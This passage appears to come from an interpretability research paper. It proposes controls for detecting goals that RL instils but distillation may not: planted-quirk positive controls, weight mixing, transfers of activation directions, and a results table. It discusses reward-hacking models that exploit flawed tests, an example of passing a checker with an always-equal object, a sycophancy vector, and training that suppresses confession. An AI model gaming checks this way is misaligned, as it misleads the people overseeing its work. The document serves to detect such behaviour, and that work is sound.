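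### Planting a goal on purpose

A search that finds no goal is informative only if it would have found one that was there. Researchers can test this with a positive control: they train the same goal into one model with RL and into another with distillation, then check whether the search recovers it from each. Repeating this with progressively weaker versions of the goal gives a detection limit, the weakest version that the search reliably finds.

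A null result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a goal when the tool detects such goals more often. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a goal, and the tool never reports a goal that isn't there. If the tool finds 90% of such goals, a null result lowers the probability to about 9%. If it finds 5.6% of them, the probability falls only to about 49%.

Szablewski and colleagues used SFT or DPO to build 61 models, each with one of three planted quirks: belief in false facts about cake, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 students on text from these models or from prompted ones. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.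 It helped identify the quirk correctly in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for students of those models. For students whose teachers had learned through DPO, the rate was 5.6%.

If a goal is harder to read after distillation, a tool could find it in the RL model but miss it in the distilled one, suggesting a difference that doesn't exist. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, which a student doesn't inherit from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers. Their students learned from chat answers and had a different base model from their teachers, so the gap may be a different size for models distilled from reasoning traces. Even so, the detection limit has to be measured separately for each training route.

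Published sets of models with planted behaviours cover only part of what this control needs. Sheshadri and colleagues used only SFT to plant the behaviours in AuditBench, and *How to train your model organism* compares SFT with DPO. None of these sets includes a behaviour planted by RL on the model's own answers, although others may. The programming models that Beigi and colleagues trained with flawed tests could serve as the RL half, since the researchers knew which loopholes would earn reward. Students trained to imitate those models could serve as the distilled half.

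Most planted quirks are also poor substitutes for a goal. A model trained to mention submarines, for example, can do so without trying to bring anything about. A better control would be a model trained to pursue an outcome it can reach in several ways, such as passing a particular checker, and confirmed to switch methods when one stops working.

To produce weaker versions, researchers could use a method from *How to train your model organism*, which mixes the weights of the planted model with those of its base:

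W(mixed) = (1 − q) × W(base) + q × W(planted)

At q = 1 the planted model is unchanged, and at q = 0 only the base remains. The paper uses this to make planted models behave more naturally, but lowering q in steps would also produce a series of weaker goals. Halving q may not halve the behaviour, so researchers would have to measure the goal's strength at each step.

An RL model and a distilled one should be matched in general ability as well as in the strength of the planted goal. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Without matching, the tool may work better on one model only because the other lost more general ability in training.

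The choice of crosscoder greatly affects how many planted behaviours it finds. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares several types on ten models with behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning. It counts a success only if a researcher can steer the model with a feature the crosscoder found. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five models with one setting and four with another. A version that designates some features as shared succeeded on six. The paper's new design, which reserves features for what the models don't share and sends the activation differences through them, succeeded on all ten. The new design's own developers produced these figures, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong signals. Still, a standard crosscoder missed at least half of the known behaviours, so it is risky to treat an empty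 result after RL as evidence that nothing changed.

The control must also score whether the tool found the planted goal, not just a difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Two methods that compared its outputs with those of the original model reported that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken. These were real side effects, but neither method found the assumption. Internal tools can also be misread. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigating model sometimes failed to use a tool, could not separate its evidence from noise, or drew no useful hypothesis from it. Scoring the tool's output and the investigator's conclusion separately would show which had failed.

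### Holding the text constant

An ordinary distilled model and an RL model differ in both their training text and their training method. To separate these two factors, a researcher can train a copy of the RL model's base to imitate the RL model's outputs. This student and the RL model then produce similar text but were trained by different methods. The researcher can compare both with an ordinary distilled model, which was trained on a different teacher's traces.

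If the candidate feature appears in the RL model and its student but not in the ordinary distilled model, training on the RL model's text was enough to pass it on. If the feature appears only in the RL model, and the positive control shows that the tool could have found it in the student, the training route matters. The researcher would still need to match the models' scores and learning rates as closely as possible, since a student that has learned less may lack the feature for that reason alone.

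The student should imitate a random sample of the RL model's outputs, including wrong ones, because keeping only correct answers would add information about the outcome to the student's training. The student could also acquire a goal through subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this by giving teachers and students different base models. A test of RL against imitation needs a shared base, so a goal that appears in the student could have come from subliminal learning. A second student with a different base would help to show whether the visible content of the text was enough to pass on the goal.

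In the nearest existing result, Yu and colleagues found that SFT on an RL model's correct answers added no features to a smaller student. But the student and teacher had different base models, and the researchers did not test whether any of the features were related to goals.

### Moving the difference from one model to the other

The last check asks whether the candidate change is enough to make a model pursue the outcome. The researcher adds it to the distilled model and removes it from the RL model. If it is a direction in the activations, this means adding or subtracting a vector at each token. If it is a change in the weights, and both models have the same base, the transfer is

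W(new) = W(distilled) + W(RL) − W(base)

Researchers must then measure the effect of the same change on choices where pursuing the outcome and imitating the teacher lead to different actions. Suppose a teacher always passed a flawed checker by returning an object that compares equal to anything. The test prompt explains that the checker now rejects such objects but accepts answers copied from its list of examples. A model that imitates the teacher would still return the object, while one that tries to pass would copy the listed answers. Similar tests in maths, writing and tool use would show whether the effect extends beyond this one exploit. In some of them, only the honest solution should pass, so that a general tendency to cheat can't produce the same score.

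Random changes of equal size are an essential control, because any large disturbance can alter a model's choices. A candidate that is no different from a random direction has a 1 in 20 chance of having a greater effect than all of 19 random directions, and a 1 in 100 chance with 99. But random directions may be too easy to beat, since many of them hardly affect what the model computes. Features of similar strength that represent something else, such as a writing style, are a stricter comparison.

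Yu and colleagues made a transfer of this kind when they added feature changes to one distilled student and removed them from another, although neither student was an RL model. The student that received the changes gained 2.7 points in maths (95% interval 0.5 to 6.0). In a control that assigned the changes to the wrong features, both students' scores moved the opposite way, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

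The shuffled control change was slightly smaller than the real one, at 4.5% of the length of the activations compared with 6.2%. That doesn't explain why the two had opposite effects, but a test for a goal should rescale its controls to match. The experiment measured accuracy, which would rise whether the transferred features helped the student pursue correct answers or just improved its notation.

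Directions can also transfer between models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic and found the shared crosscoder features most similar to it. They then replaced each feature's Llama direction with its Qwen direction and averaged these, weighting closer matches more heavily. Adding the resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. No single crosscoder feature was close to the original vector, so the method didn't depend on the crosscoder having isolated sycophancy.

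Published transfers of weight changes are less relevant here. The mixing method above moves a model back towards its own base. Sheshadri and colleagues added together two sets of weight changes, one that planted a behaviour and one that discouraged confession, but they had trained the second on a model that already had the first. Neither tests whether a change learned by RL still works when added to a model trained by distillation.

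A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the distilled model's later layers may not use the direction in the same way, or the goal may depend on several changes that have to be transferred together. Researchers should therefore first transfer a goal they planted themselves. If that fails too, the problem is probably the method.

### What each result would support

The table assumes that the researcher has repeated each training run and each crosscoder with several seeds.

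| Result | Reading it would support |
|---|---|
| RL and distilled models differ no more than two RL runs do | No evidence that the training route matters |
| They differ more than that, but the tool misses planted goals | The models differ, but the search can't show whether either has a goal |
| The tool finds planted goals in both kinds of model and nothing in the real ones | Any goal like the planted ones is probably below the detection limit |
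| The tool finds planted goals only in RL models, and a candidate only in the real RL model | The distilled model may have the same goal in a form the tool can't detect |
| A candidate appears in the RL model and in the student trained on its outputs | Imitating the RL model's text is enough to pass the change on |
| A candidate appears in the RL model but not in that student, where the tool could have found it | RL produces a change that imitating the same model's text does not |
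| Moving the candidate changes wording or length but not choices between outcomes | The change is a habit or style |
| Removing it weakens pursuit of the outcome in the RL model, but adding it to the distilled model does nothing | The change contributes to a goal but may need other parts that the distilled model lacks |
| Adding and removing it shift choices towards and away from the outcome in varied tasks, and controls of equal size do not | The change is goal-related |
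| The change passes that transfer test and is absent from the student trained on the RL model's outputs | The goal-related change comes from RL rather than from the text |
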